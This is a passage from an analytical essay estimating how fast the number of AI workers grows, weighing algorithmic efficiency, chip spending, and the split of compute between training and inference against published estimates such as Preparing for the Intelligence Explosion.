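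If total inference capacity grew 2.5x in the same year, the AI labour force grew 4 × 2.5 = 10x. Multiplying the raw price fall by 2.5 would overstate this growth as 30x, because it counts the cheaper chips twice, since they helped to produce the growth in capacity, and treats the lower margin as extra work. Some of the remaining 4x may also come from training a smaller model for longer. The number of workers would still rise 4x, but part of that increase would come from the chips used for training.

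Prices can change even when the model stays the same. In one week of November 2026, overfeed.news listed price increases of 33% on input and 67% on output for one of China's Qwen models, and a 53% cut for another. With chips in short supply, a host may also raise its prices because customers have few alternatives.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) try to remove these influences. They use only open models, which any company can host, so competition should keep margins low. They then divide out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining gain is 3.22x a year, with an interval from 1.54x to 6.75x. This figure still includes gains from any extra training compute or special preparation for the benchmarks, so it is more likely to overstate than understate what algorithms contributed.

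| What researchers measured | What they held fixed | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of 231 models, 2012–2023 | Loss | about 3x |
| Training time, 2019–2026 | Loss of GPT-2 | 2.5x |
| Training compute of small models, 2019–2025 | Benchmark score | 1.9x |
| Least training compute of any model so far | Benchmark score | 16x–60x |
| Price of running open models, adjusted for hardware | Benchmark score | 3.2x (1.5x–6.8x) |
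| Raw price of running models | Benchmark score | 9x–900x |

The 3x for training and the 3.2x for inference are similar largely by coincidence, because they measure different things over different periods. The 3.2x is the most suitable figure in the table for counting workers on tasks that AI can already do. With 3.2x instead of the 10x in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the AI population grows 8x a year rather than 25x.

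The interval around that figure is wide. Tadepalli found that estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude, more than estimates of any other input to the model. If compute grows 2.5x a year, the AI labour force would grow between 3.9x and 17x a year across the 3.2x estimate's interval. After three years, it would be between 57 and 4,800 times its original size.

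## Dividing chips between training and running models

Only chips that run finished models add to the workforce today. Developers use the rest to train new models and test ideas for them, which determines how good and how cheap later AI workers will be.

Suppose a company splits its chips evenly and its models do 100 units of work a year. If it moved every chip to running models, it would do 200 units a year, but the models would stop improving. If it kept the split and got 3.2 times as much work per operation after a year, the recent rate for open models, it would do 320 units in the second year. It would then be slightly ahead over the two years, with 420 units to 400. (A real company would lose less by stopping, because it could copy other developers' published methods.)

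### Who uses the chips

OpenAI divided its computing capacity roughly evenly between research and running models in 2025, according to Epoch AI. In 2024, more of it went to research, mostly for experiments rather than for training the final models. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training.

The boundary between training and running models is blurry. Much of reinforcement learning consists of running the model, and developers also use AI workers for their own research. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson values this use at the prices outside customers pay. If OpenAI counts the computing those agents use as research, its inference share understates its AI labour force.

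The evidence behind Epoch AI's estimates of total use is stronger for OpenAI than for Anthropic. OpenAI has published the power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converts into chips using Nvidia's sales mix. For Anthropic, the main source is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors how much power its rival had. The last two columns of the table show the estimates as shares of the world's working capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts that capacity at 16 million H100-equivalents if chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six.

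| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | 5% |
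| All five | 6.1 million | | 38% | 51% |

The five best-equipped developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. Much of the rest ranked posts, picked advertisements, generated images or ran smaller companies' models. A chip that picks advertisements isn't running an AI worker as the growth models define one, so the world's total capacity overstates the AI labour force.

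It also means that leading developers' computing capacity can grow faster than chip production for a while. OpenAI's capacity quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if two developers with a combined 20% of the world's capacity kept growing at those rates, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they could not grow much faster than chip production.

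### Train once, deploy many

A person's education benefits only one worker, but a developer that trains a model once can run as many copies as its chips allow. The developer can therefore afford to spend far more on training a model than anyone could spend on educating a person. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* gives a rule of thumb that running a model once takes about the square root of the number of operations used to train it. If training took 10^26 operations, running the model once takes roughly 10^13. The developer could then run it about ten trillion times before using as many operations as training did.

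Doubling all compute can therefore more than double the work done. With twice the inference compute, a company can run twice as many copies, and with twice the training compute, each copy can do more per operation. Epoch AI derives the size of the effect from two assumptions. Let f(T, I) be the work done with training compute T and inference compute I. The first assumption is that twice as many copies of a model do twice as much work:

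f(T, I) = g(T) × I

The second is that a developer can replace training compute with inference compute. If it trains with x times less, it can still get the same work done by using x^c times more inference:

f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c)

This holds for any x, so we can set x equal to T. The right-hand side becomes f(1, I × T^c), which by the first assumption equals g(1) × I × T^c. Since g(1) is a constant, the work done is proportional to I × T^c.

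The constant c measures how much inference a developer saves by training more. Epoch AI's earlier research suggests a value around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At c = 1, the formula gives the following results for four models, with compute in units of 10^26 operations.

| Model | Training compute | Inference compute | Total compute | Work done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
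| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Model D uses twice as much compute as model A and does four times as much work. It would do 2.8 times as much if c were 0.5, and twice as much if extra training did not reduce the compute needed for inference.

By the same formula, work is greatest when training gets a share of c / (1 + c) of the chips, which is half when c is 1 and a third when c is 0.5. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* likewise concludes that developers should use comparable amounts of compute for both, and finds that OpenAI roughly did. The company was generating about 36 trillion tokens a year, at a time when developers trained models on around 10 trillion tokens and each training token took about three times as much compute as a generated one. If generating a trillion tokens takes one unit of compute, that is 36 units for inference and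 30 for training.

OpenAI's even split in 2025 may not be further support, because the formula counts only the compute that creates the model in use. If most research compute still went to experiments in 2025, final training runs got much less than half of OpenAI's compute. Experiments can lead to better algorithms, a benefit the formula leaves out.

In Erdil and Besiroglu's growth model, the economy settles at a constant growth rate, but with "train once, deploy many", growth speeds up. Epoch AI illustrates this with an economy in which AI workers make chips, all output goes into more chips, and chips never wear out. The stock of chips then grows at a rate proportional to T^c, where T here is all the training compute ever used, so at c = 1 the growth rate doubles whenever T does. This treats every old training run as if it still contributed. Developers train many new models from scratch,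 but this matters little while compute grows so fast that recent runs make up most of the total.

### When more training stops helping

Developers can trade training compute for inference compute, or the reverse, in several ways. They can use less compute for inference by training a small model for longer or by distilling a large one. They can use less for training by having a model reason step by step, or by having it produce several answers and choose the best. Each method eventually stops working, and Epoch AI says that even combinations of them usually work over only a few orders of magnitude of compute.

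We can calculate how quickly one of them can run out. Suppose a model's avoidable error has two parts, one inversely proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.3 and the other inversely proportional to the amount of training text raised to the same power. These exponents are close to what experiments on language models have found. We start with the best model for a given training budget, in which the two parts are equal, and shrink it while adding enough text to keep the total error the same.

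| Model size (and inference compute per token) | Training text | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 1/4 | 11 | 2.8 |
| 1/8 | 810 | 100 |

The first halving of the model's size raises training compute by 20%. The second multiplies it by a further 2.3, and the third by a further 36. No amount of training text makes up for shrinking the model to less than about a tenth of its original size. In the formula, c is 3.8 for the first halving, 0.8 for the second and 0.2 for the third. Patel and Han estimate that frontier models get up to 100 times as much training as would be best if only training compute mattered, which suggests that developers have already made most of the gains that take little extra training compute.

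Increasing returns don't require an unlimited trade-off, however. Suppose c is 1 and the trade-off works only while training compute is between 1 and 100 times inference compute. A developer has 10 units of training and 0.1 of inference. It runs 100 times as many copies, which takes 10 units of inference and does 100 times the work. Then it trades back to 100 units of training and 1 of inference, with the same output. Both kinds of compute are now ten times what they were, and the developer gets 100 times as much work done without ever leaving the permitted range. (In general, if the top of the range is r times the bottom, such a step multiplies both by r^(1/(1+c)). Epoch AI's proof has the exponent as 1 + c, which would overshoot the range, but the conclusion still holds.)

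Every task also needs some minimum of computation, which sets a harder limit. Producing an original token takes at least one operation, so the compute per token can't fall forever. Epoch AI therefore concludes that increasing returns last for some number of doublings and then stop, at a point that depends on the task. That point may be close for simple tasks such as sorting emails. The argument for increasing returns is more convincing for research or long software projects, where a better model can still save a lot of compute by making fewer mistakes.

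### More tokens for the same job

The AI labour force can grow more slowly than inference capacity if each task takes more tokens. Reasoning adds tokens, and so do the steps agents take to read files, run programs and check the results. NVIDIA cites data from OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, in which one agentic request uses 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat request. The average prompt had also grown about fourfold.

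If tokens per task triple while token capacity grows 4.6x, the number of tasks grows only about 1.5x. Whether this is a loss depends on how much the extra tokens improve the results. Suppose an agent used 200,000 tokens per task and now uses 600,000. If its success rate rises from 50% to 75%, each completed task takes an average of 800,000 tokens instead of 400,000, so the same chips complete half as many tasks. If the rate rises from 10% to 60%, the average falls from 2 million tokens to 1 million, and the chips complete twice as many. This assumes that failures are easy to spot. When checking takes a person hours, a higher success rate is worth more than in these examples.

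Many of the extra tokens are text the model has read before. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, compared with 1.4 trillion for humans, and that the agents were mostly rereading earlier text.

In the coding sessions in Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), an agent takes up to 200 turns, and at each turn the model receives the history so far, which averages about 27,000 tokens. A 200-turn session with that average would give the model 5.4 million tokens in total. The longest input is about 131,000 tokens, so if each turn only added to the history, at least 97% of the total would be repetition. Because repeated text takes little computation when it is cached, growth in total tokens is a poor measure of growth in the AI labour force.

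The number of tokens in a human working day is just as uncertain. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, first assumed 140 million tokens for eight hours of human work and later lowered this to about 10 million. The figures behind Epoch AI's count of OpenAI's digital workers range from 240,000 to 8 million tokens.

### Is there enough capacity, or too much?

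In May 2026, Epoch AI compared the world's inference capacity with demand. It estimated that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could together generate 6 billion tokens a second when running a model like Kimi K2.6 on requests with 25,000 tokens of input, a typical length for coding agents.

Epoch AI estimated potential demand by looking at software engineers. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which comes to roughly a million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. About 14 million engineers worldwide use AI daily. If all of them used it at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The top of that range is probably too high, because $300 is a spending limit, not an average.

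Token use at Google and across all providers has been growing about 10x a year, while capacity at a fixed model size has been growing 3.4x. If both rates continued, engineers' demand would exceed capacity, which starts at 6 billion tokens a second, in about five months under the high estimate of demand and in a little over three years under the low one. Epoch AI concluded that a shortage was likely near, especially for agents with long contexts. Anthropic had already cut customers' quotas at peak hours.

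Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, raise the opposite possibility. They estimate that using only 20% of the computing capacity produced from 2025 to 2027 to run models for paying customers would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. Even if leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold every year, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

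A glut in 2028 could still follow a shortage now, because chips ordered during a shortage arrive later. Current prices also don't reliably predict revenue in 2027. Epoch AI reported in October that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance had been falling about 13x a year. If prices keep falling, buyers could use all of that capacity and still pay much less than $2.6 trillion. The worker count depends on whether the chips are in use, and in late 2026 they mostly seem to be.

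### From chips to workers

Li and Bye start from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, convert them into GB300-equivalents and multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once. They estimate that the chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could support 30 to 170 million agents on frontier models. The range for Claude Fable 5 alone is 30 to 60 million. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could support 1.9 billion.

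If the frontier agents ran nonstop, each would work 4.2 times a full-time employee's hours, and together they would supply as many hours as about 140 to 720 million people working full time. This estimate assumes that all the chips run agents all the time and that an hour of an agent's work is equal to an hour of a person's.

We can drop these assumptions and convert one million GB300s into a number of agents. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that a GB300 supported 57.5 agents at once on DeepSeek V4 Pro in Artificial Analysis' test. At that rate, one million chips would support 57.5 million agents. If Li and Bye used a similar figure, their 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million chips, and their frontier estimates would work out to between 1 and 5 agents per chip.

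How much work an agent can do also depends on its speed. Epoch AI treats 35 tokens a second as roughly the slowest speed users find acceptable, and found that leading models ran at about 30 to 60. At 35 tokens a second, an agent writes 126,000 tokens an hour. That makes it slightly faster than a person if an hour of human work takes 100,000 tokens, but if the same work takes a million, the agent needs about eight hours.

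| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| GB300s installed | 1 million | 1 million |
| Share of chips running finished models | 20% | 50% |
| Frontier agents per chip | 1 | 5 |
| Simultaneous agents | 200,000 | 2.5 million |
| Share of the time they have work | 50% | 100% |
| Hours available, relative to a full-time employee | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Tokens written per second | 35 | 35 |
| Tokens per hour of human work | 1 million | 100,000 |
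| Hours of human work done per hour | 0.13 | 1.26 |
| Human-equivalent workers | 53,000 | 13 million |

The high case is 250 times the low one, and the largest part of that gap, a factor of 10, comes from tokens per hour of human work. That range is based on GPT-5 doing software tasks, so newer models and other kinds of work could fall outside it. The low case is unlikely because it combines the pessimistic values for every input.

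Half of the million chips could run 29 million agents at once, instead of 2.5 million, if they ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, though this weaker model would fail at more of the work. Even the best models can't do every job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tried real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

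Scaling the table from one million chips to 33 million gives between 1.7 and 440 million human-equivalent workers. By comparison, the United States had 135 million full-time workers in 2024, according to *Counting AGIs*, a post on LessWrong. If half of the chips ran finished models, with five agents per chip and constant work, AI agents would match that number as long as an hour of human work took at most about 320,000 tokens.

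## How much each driver contributes

Sales of AI computing capacity grew about 2.8x between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, because buyers spent more and each dollar bought more capacity. Algorithms also improved over that year. We can use log shares to divide the resulting growth of the AI labour force among these drivers, but the shares depend on how we split the hardware contribution and on whether algorithms would have improved as fast without the extra chips.

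### Spending and performance per dollar

Epoch AI's price-performance data list how much buyers spent on each kind of chip in each quarter, so growth in spending and growth in performance per dollar can both be calculated from the same sales. In the last quarter of 2024, buyers spent $38.5 billion (in 2025 dollars), and the average dollar bought 1.29 times as much performance as a dollar spent on H100s at their 2025 price. A year later, they spent $60.1 billion, and the average dollar bought 2.33 times the same H100 baseline. Spending therefore grew 1.56x and performance per dollar grew 1.8x. On a log scale, spending accounts for 43% of hardware growth and performance per dollar for 57%.

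The year before, spending mattered much more.

| Period | Spending | Performance per dollar | Capacity sold | Log share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 to end of 2024 | 2.5x | 1.4x | 3.6x | 71% |
| End of 2024 to end of 2025 | 1.6x | 1.8x | 2.8x | 43% |
| Yearly average of both | 2.0x | 1.6x | 3.2x | 59% |

Most of the change comes from the switch to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which happened largely in 2025. The main driver appears to be better chips in years when the chip generation changes, and spending in the years between.

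Each driver's share also depends on how operations are counted. Rating the GB300 by its eight-bit speed lowers the growth in performance per dollar in 2025 to about 1.5x and raises spending's share from 43% to 53%.

A simpler estimate uses two headline trends from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026. Capacity sold grows 2.5x a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49x, which would leave 1.68x for spending, a share of 57%. The trends aren't strictly comparable, because the first starts in 2024 and the second in 2023, and they count operations differently. The result is still plausible, mostly because the errors this introduces are small.

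### Number of chips and performance per chip

Hardware growth can also be split into growth in the number of chips and growth in performance per chip. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers and fitted trends to the 57 that were among the world's ten fastest when they started operating, between 2019 and early 2025. The performance of these systems grew 2.5x a year. The number of chips and performance per chip each grew 1.6x a year, so each has a log share of about half.

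The fastest systems at the start and end of the period show the same pattern. In 2019, Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had 27,648 Nvidia V100s. In March 2025, xAI's Colossus had 200,000 newer Nvidia chips and more than 50 times Summit's performance. It had about seven times as many chips, and each chip had at least seven times the performance of a V100.

But the hardware cost of the leading systems grew 1.9x a year, faster than the number of chips. Hardware cost per chip therefore rose about 19% a year, so performance per dollar grew only about 1.3x a year, more slowly than performance per chip.

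| Split of the growth of leading AI supercomputers | Growth in quantity | Growth in performance per unit | Log share of quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| By number of chips | 1.6x | 1.6x | 50% |
| By hardware cost | 1.9x | 1.3x | 70% |
| By power | 2.0x | 1.3x | 70% |

The right row to use depends on the purpose. If a company's hardware budget had stopped growing in 2019, its computing capacity would still have grown about 1.3x a year as chips improved. That is less than the 1.6x in the first row because the better chips also cost more, so the company would have had to buy fewer of them each year. The split by number is useful for someone who has to connect the chips to each other, the split by cost is the right one for the growth model, and the split by power is the right one for a company short of electricity.

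The difference is even larger for the whole market in 2025. In Epoch AI's January sales data, the number of chips accounts for about 25% of that year's growth in capacity, while spending accounts for 57%.

The leading supercomputers are also not typical of all AI hardware. Pilz and colleagues note that performance per chip grew only 1.28x to 1.38x a year among AI chips generally, depending on the numerical precision. They attribute the faster growth in leading supercomputers to owners preferring leading chips. Their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so figures for the whole market are a better basis for counting workers.

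Spending has only recently accounted for a large share of the growth in computing capacity. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) used official American statistics to estimate the country's total stock of computing capacity over several decades. The stock grew almost entirely because the price of computing fell, while investment rose much more modestly. In 2010, the same split would have attributed nearly all the growth to better and cheaper chips. Prices can fall for a long time without computing taking up a larger share of the economy's output, but spending can't grow 1.6x or 2x a year for long without doing so.

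### Adding algorithms

We can estimate the growth of the AI labour force by combining 2.5x a year from hardware with three rates of algorithmic progress. The middle case uses the earlier rate of 3x a year, which is close to the measured gain in running open models. The low case uses the bottom of the interval for that gain, and the high case uses the 10x in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

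| Case | Algorithms | AI labour force | Doubling time | Log share of hardware | Log share of algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.5x | 3.8x | 6 months | 69% | 31% |
| Middle | 3x | 7.5x | 4 months | 45% | 55% |
| High | 10x | 25x | 2.6 months | 28% | 72% |

Spending and performance per dollar each account for very roughly half of the hardware share. In the middle case, each contributes about 23%, and algorithms contribute slightly more than the two combined.

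The shares vary less than the growth rates do. Going from the middle case to the high one raises the share of algorithms by 17 percentage points, but makes the AI labour force 37 times larger after three years. A poor estimate of algorithmic progress may therefore be good enough to identify the biggest driver, but not to predict the number of AI workers.

Estimates of training efficiency mostly fall between the middle and high cases. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on a common scale and uses two families of Llama models to estimate gains of 4x to 8x a year, which would give algorithms a 60–69% share. Epoch AI's Anson Ho guesses 10x a year, including the training that follows pretraining, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, or shares from 43% to 81%. These figures are for training, so using them here assumes that the efficiency of running models improves equally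 fast.

Other published shares are fractions of a different total. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a LessWrong post by Eli, attributes about 55% of AI progress to software, the same share as in the middle case. But it compares software gains of 6.3x a year with 4.5x growth in the compute used to train a model. With compute growing that much faster, a 3x software gain would account for only 42% of progress. These are also shares of the growth in models' capability, rather than in the number of models that can run.

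### The calculation behind 25x a year

The high case has the longest published argument. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* bases its 2.5x a year for inference compute on two rough estimates. The first is the growth in the total computing capacity of Nvidia's AI chips, which had been 2.3x a year since 2019. The second combines 2–3x annual growth in AI companies' revenue with a 1.35x annual improvement in chip performance per dollar, which suggests about 2.7x a year if spending on inference grew at the low end of the revenue range. Both estimates are close to the growth in chip sales since the paper was published.

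The 10x figure for inference efficiency is based on falling token prices. In late 2022, a million tokens from GPT-3.5 cost $20. By early 2025, a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, cost about $0.04 per million tokens and scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That is a 500-fold fall in under three years, which the paper rounds to 10x a year. Multiplying this by 2.5 gives 25x.

Multiplying a raw price fall by 2.5 counts cheaper chips twice, because the raw fall already reflects them. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5–10x a year for frontier models, and it estimates that better algorithms contributed about 3x a year.

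The paper's other argument for 10x is based on growth in training. Training compute was growing 4.5x a year and training efficiency 3x, so effective training compute was growing 13.5x a year, or "over 10x". The paper then assumes that doubling effective training compute halves the cost of running a model of fixed capability. If so, 10x more effective training compute cuts that cost to a tenth, so the same budget can run 10x as much.

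A footnote gives evidence for and against this. In experiments with a simple board game, ten times as much training cut the computation needed during play by a factor of about 15, which is more than the paper's estimate requires. But the compute needed to run a language model falls only with the square root of a saving in training compute. A 10x gain in training efficiency then cuts the compute needed to run the model by a factor of only √10, or about 3.2, and the AI population grows 8x a year instead of 25x.

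The disagreement is about c, the constant in the formula for dividing chips between training and running models. Full conversion means c = 1, and the square root means c = 0.5. Epoch AI's rough estimate of 1 allows for several methods of saving inference compute, so the paper's assumption isn't unreasonable for the next few years, though it is much harder to satisfy over a decade.

The paper also has scenarios for slower and faster growth. The "moderate" and "rapid" scenarios cover the coming decade. The other two cover the decade after AI research effort matches that of all human researchers. The last column of the table uses the square root instead of full conversion.

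| Yearly growth | Training compute | Training efficiency | Inference compute | AI research effort, as published | With the square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trends in early 2025 | 4.5x | 3x | 2.5x | at least 25x | 9x |
| Moderate | 2.5x | 2x | 2.5x | at least 12x | 6x |
| Rapid | 2.5x | 8x | 2.5x | at least 50x | 11x |
| Conservative, after parity | none | 2.5x | 2x | 5x | 3x |
| Aggressive, after parity | 2x | 5x | 2.5x | 25x | 8x |

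In the moderate scenario, training runs can grow another 10,000-fold before they reach limits such as available power. In the rapid scenario, AI systems also speed up research on algorithms. The conservative scenario assumes that training runs have already stopped growing when AI reaches parity and that AI researchers don't set off a feedback loop.

Over ten years, the moderate scenario multiplies effective training compute by ten million. If all of that gain were converted into inference efficiency, a task of fixed difficulty would take a ten-millionth of the inference compute it takes today, but many tasks would reach the minimum computation they need long before that. The paper argues, in effect, that nobody would use the gains this way. Developers could train smarter models instead of running more copies of the old ones, and a few much better researchers may achieve more than many average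 ones, so the paper considers 25x a year an underestimate. The 25x figure also leaves out improvements made after pretraining. Including them would raise it to 75x if they were worth another 3x a year, but that 3x is an informal estimate from Anthropic.

The correction affects the number of workers more than it affects the paper's conclusion. By the paper's estimate, research effort would have to roughly double every year to produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. Even the slowest growth in the last column is faster than that.

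Reading the 10x as algorithmic progress also overstates how much algorithms contribute to the 25x figure. The paper's second argument is that most of the gain in inference efficiency comes from larger training runs. On a log scale, 4.5x more training compute accounts for 58% of the growth in effective training compute, and 3x better algorithms account for 42%. If the efficiency gain splits in the same proportions, inference compute accounts for 28% of the total growth in the AI population, training compute for 41% and algorithms for 30%. Efficiency's share of the 25x a year is then 72% and compute's is 70%, because training compute is counted in both.

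### Algorithms that need large training runs

The splits so far all assume that algorithms would have improved regardless of growth in training compute. In the moderate scenario of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, each tenfold increase in training compute instead brings a 5.4-fold gain in training efficiency, so efficiency grows more slowly when training compute does. This ratio comes from the historical trends in the two.

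There is good evidence linking the gains from better algorithms to the amount of training compute. In the current version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a gain of 3,360x from 2012 to 2023, about half the earlier figure. Two innovations whose benefits grow with training compute account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. The switch to the Transformer contributed 352x. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text contributed 3.7x.

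This makes the log share of algorithms depend on an arbitrary choice of baseline. Suppose a developer trains ever larger models for several years with the same algorithm, a mixture-of-experts Transformer. Compared with the networks that preceded the Transformer, its training efficiency would seem to improve 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage over them grows with scale. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, its efficiency would stay constant at twice the ordinary Transformer's. If the developer's training compute grows 4.1x a year, the log share of algorithms is 26% with the first baseline and zero with the second.

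Gains from separate innovations don't always multiply. Gundlach and colleagues tested improvements on small models whose individual gains multiply to 21.7x, but the combined gain was only 7.9x. Multiplying the gains from a list of discoveries will therefore tend to overstate progress.

Roughly half of the measured progress in algorithms from 2017 to 2025, on a logarithmic scale, needed larger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* takes figures for this period from the earlier version of the reconstruction. With the actual growth in compute, training efficiency rose 21,400x, doubling about every 7 months. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations, it would have risen 155x, doubling about every 13 months.

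If the same were true of the middle case above, we would have to move half of the algorithms' 55% to compute, which would then account for about 73% of the growth. This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because the reconstruction covers training models but not running them, and the answer would change if the fixed size were not 10^18 operations.

The reconstruction also leaves out much of what has improved since 2023. Epoch AI's Ho points out that models improved a great deal in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than larger training runs do. However, Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with scale, although Gundlach and colleagues count it as a constant 2x. Forethought also suspects that reinforcement learning works better in larger models, but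 nobody has measured this cleanly.

### Algorithms that need experiments

Researchers also need chips to find out which ideas work. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review in which a University of Chicago team found that the largest past algorithmic advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. An idea that works in a small model often fails in a large one.

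Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn this into a model. It predicts METR's time horizon, the length of software task (measured by how long it takes a person) that an AI system completes half of the time. The time horizon depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A. Algorithms improve according to

improvement in A per year ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

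E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The constant λ determines how much more experiments help, and β determines how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. When E grows steadily, this rate settles down where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast:

growth rate of A = (λ / β) × growth rate of E

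Algorithms therefore improve at a rate proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, halving their growth rate also halves the rate at which algorithms improve. The time horizon then also grows half as fast, provided it is a power of effective compute.

Whitfill and colleagues checked that last condition on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which includes models of several sizes trained with nearly the same methods. Within each family, ten times as much training compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The relationship was close to a power law over four orders of magnitude, but flattened somewhat for the largest models. Their figures also imply that algorithms improved about 3.5x a year, though the 95% interval runs from about 2x to 37x.

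They then used OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute grows at about the historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. Under these forecasts, AI systems would complete month-long tasks half of the time in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. An 80% success rate on such tasks would come seven years later than on the old trend. This delay is longer because more of the progress towards an 80% success rate happens after compute growth slows. If the flattening in the largest models is real, even week-long tasks at 50% reliability would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

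These dates are probably too late. The model assumes that time horizons keep doubling every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models, though one of its four measures shows none. Developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more inference compute at about that time, so the speed-up doesn't prove that compute is unimportant. It does mean that the ratio between the growth of compute and the growth of time horizons changed during the period.

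A stronger assumption in the main model is that experiments are the only input to research. Human and AI researchers make no difference, so the model excludes any feedback loop from AI-driven research. Whitfill and colleagues also try adding human researchers, using estimates for OpenAI that give compute a weight of about one-third and people two-thirds. Halving compute growth then slows growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small mainly because training compute still affects the time horizon directly.

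*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* offers some support for the stricter version. Using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024, it finds that researchers can hardly replace compute, but this result depends heavily on the assumption that useful experiments have to keep up with the size of the largest models. Douglas and Verstyuk's estimate is near the other extreme. They infer a weight of only 20% for computing from pay in American research organisations, which depend much less on chips than a company that trains frontier models.

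### If spending stopped growing

How much the AI labour force depends on spending varies greatly with the weight of compute in research. The results below start from the middle case, in which hardware grows 2.5x a year and algorithms 3x, but assume that spending on chips stops growing while performance per dollar keeps improving 1.5x a year. They also assume that experimental compute grows as fast as all other compute, and that research staff keep growing 1.6x a year, as at OpenAI. They apply once growth has settled down.

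| Weight of compute in research | Algorithms | AI labour force | Part of the original 7.5x growth lost, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0x | 4.5x | 25% |
| 20% | 2.5x | 3.7x | 35% |
| 33% | 2.2x | 3.3x | 40% |
| 100% | 1.6x | 2.4x | 56% |

The first row is the ordinary log share of spending. If compute has a weight of a third, spending accounts for 40% of the growth instead of 25%, because it also pays for the experiments behind better algorithms. In the last row, the AI labour force still more than doubles every year, but after three years it is about a sixth as large as it would be if algorithms improved independently.

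The slowdown would be gradual. Suppose compute is the only input and β is 1. If experimental compute stopped growing, efficiency would rise by the same absolute amount each year under the equation above. Algorithms that had been improving 3x a year would improve 2.1x in the first year, 1.5x in the second and 1.3x in the third. A forecast based only on the first year might therefore underestimate how much algorithmic progress depends on new chips.

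Algorithms also affect spending on chips. Pilz and colleagues argue that growth in AI computing both depended on the industry's increasing economic importance and contributed to it. Companies would hardly have spent $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025 if models had been no better than in 2019. If algorithms had stalled, the AI labour force would have lost their direct contribution and probably much of this spending too. The ordinary log share can therefore understate how much depends on algorithms, just as it understates how much depends on chips.

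## When more AI workers do not mean more output

A hospital with a thousand AI clerks for every nurse can't treat a thousand times as many patients. It would finish its paperwork immediately, but patients would still have to wait for a nurse. This limit doesn't appear in the growth model with interchangeable workers, because that model assumes AI can do every job. If AI can't, output depends on both the number of AI workers and how much of the economy's work they can do.

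### Output when AI can do only some tasks

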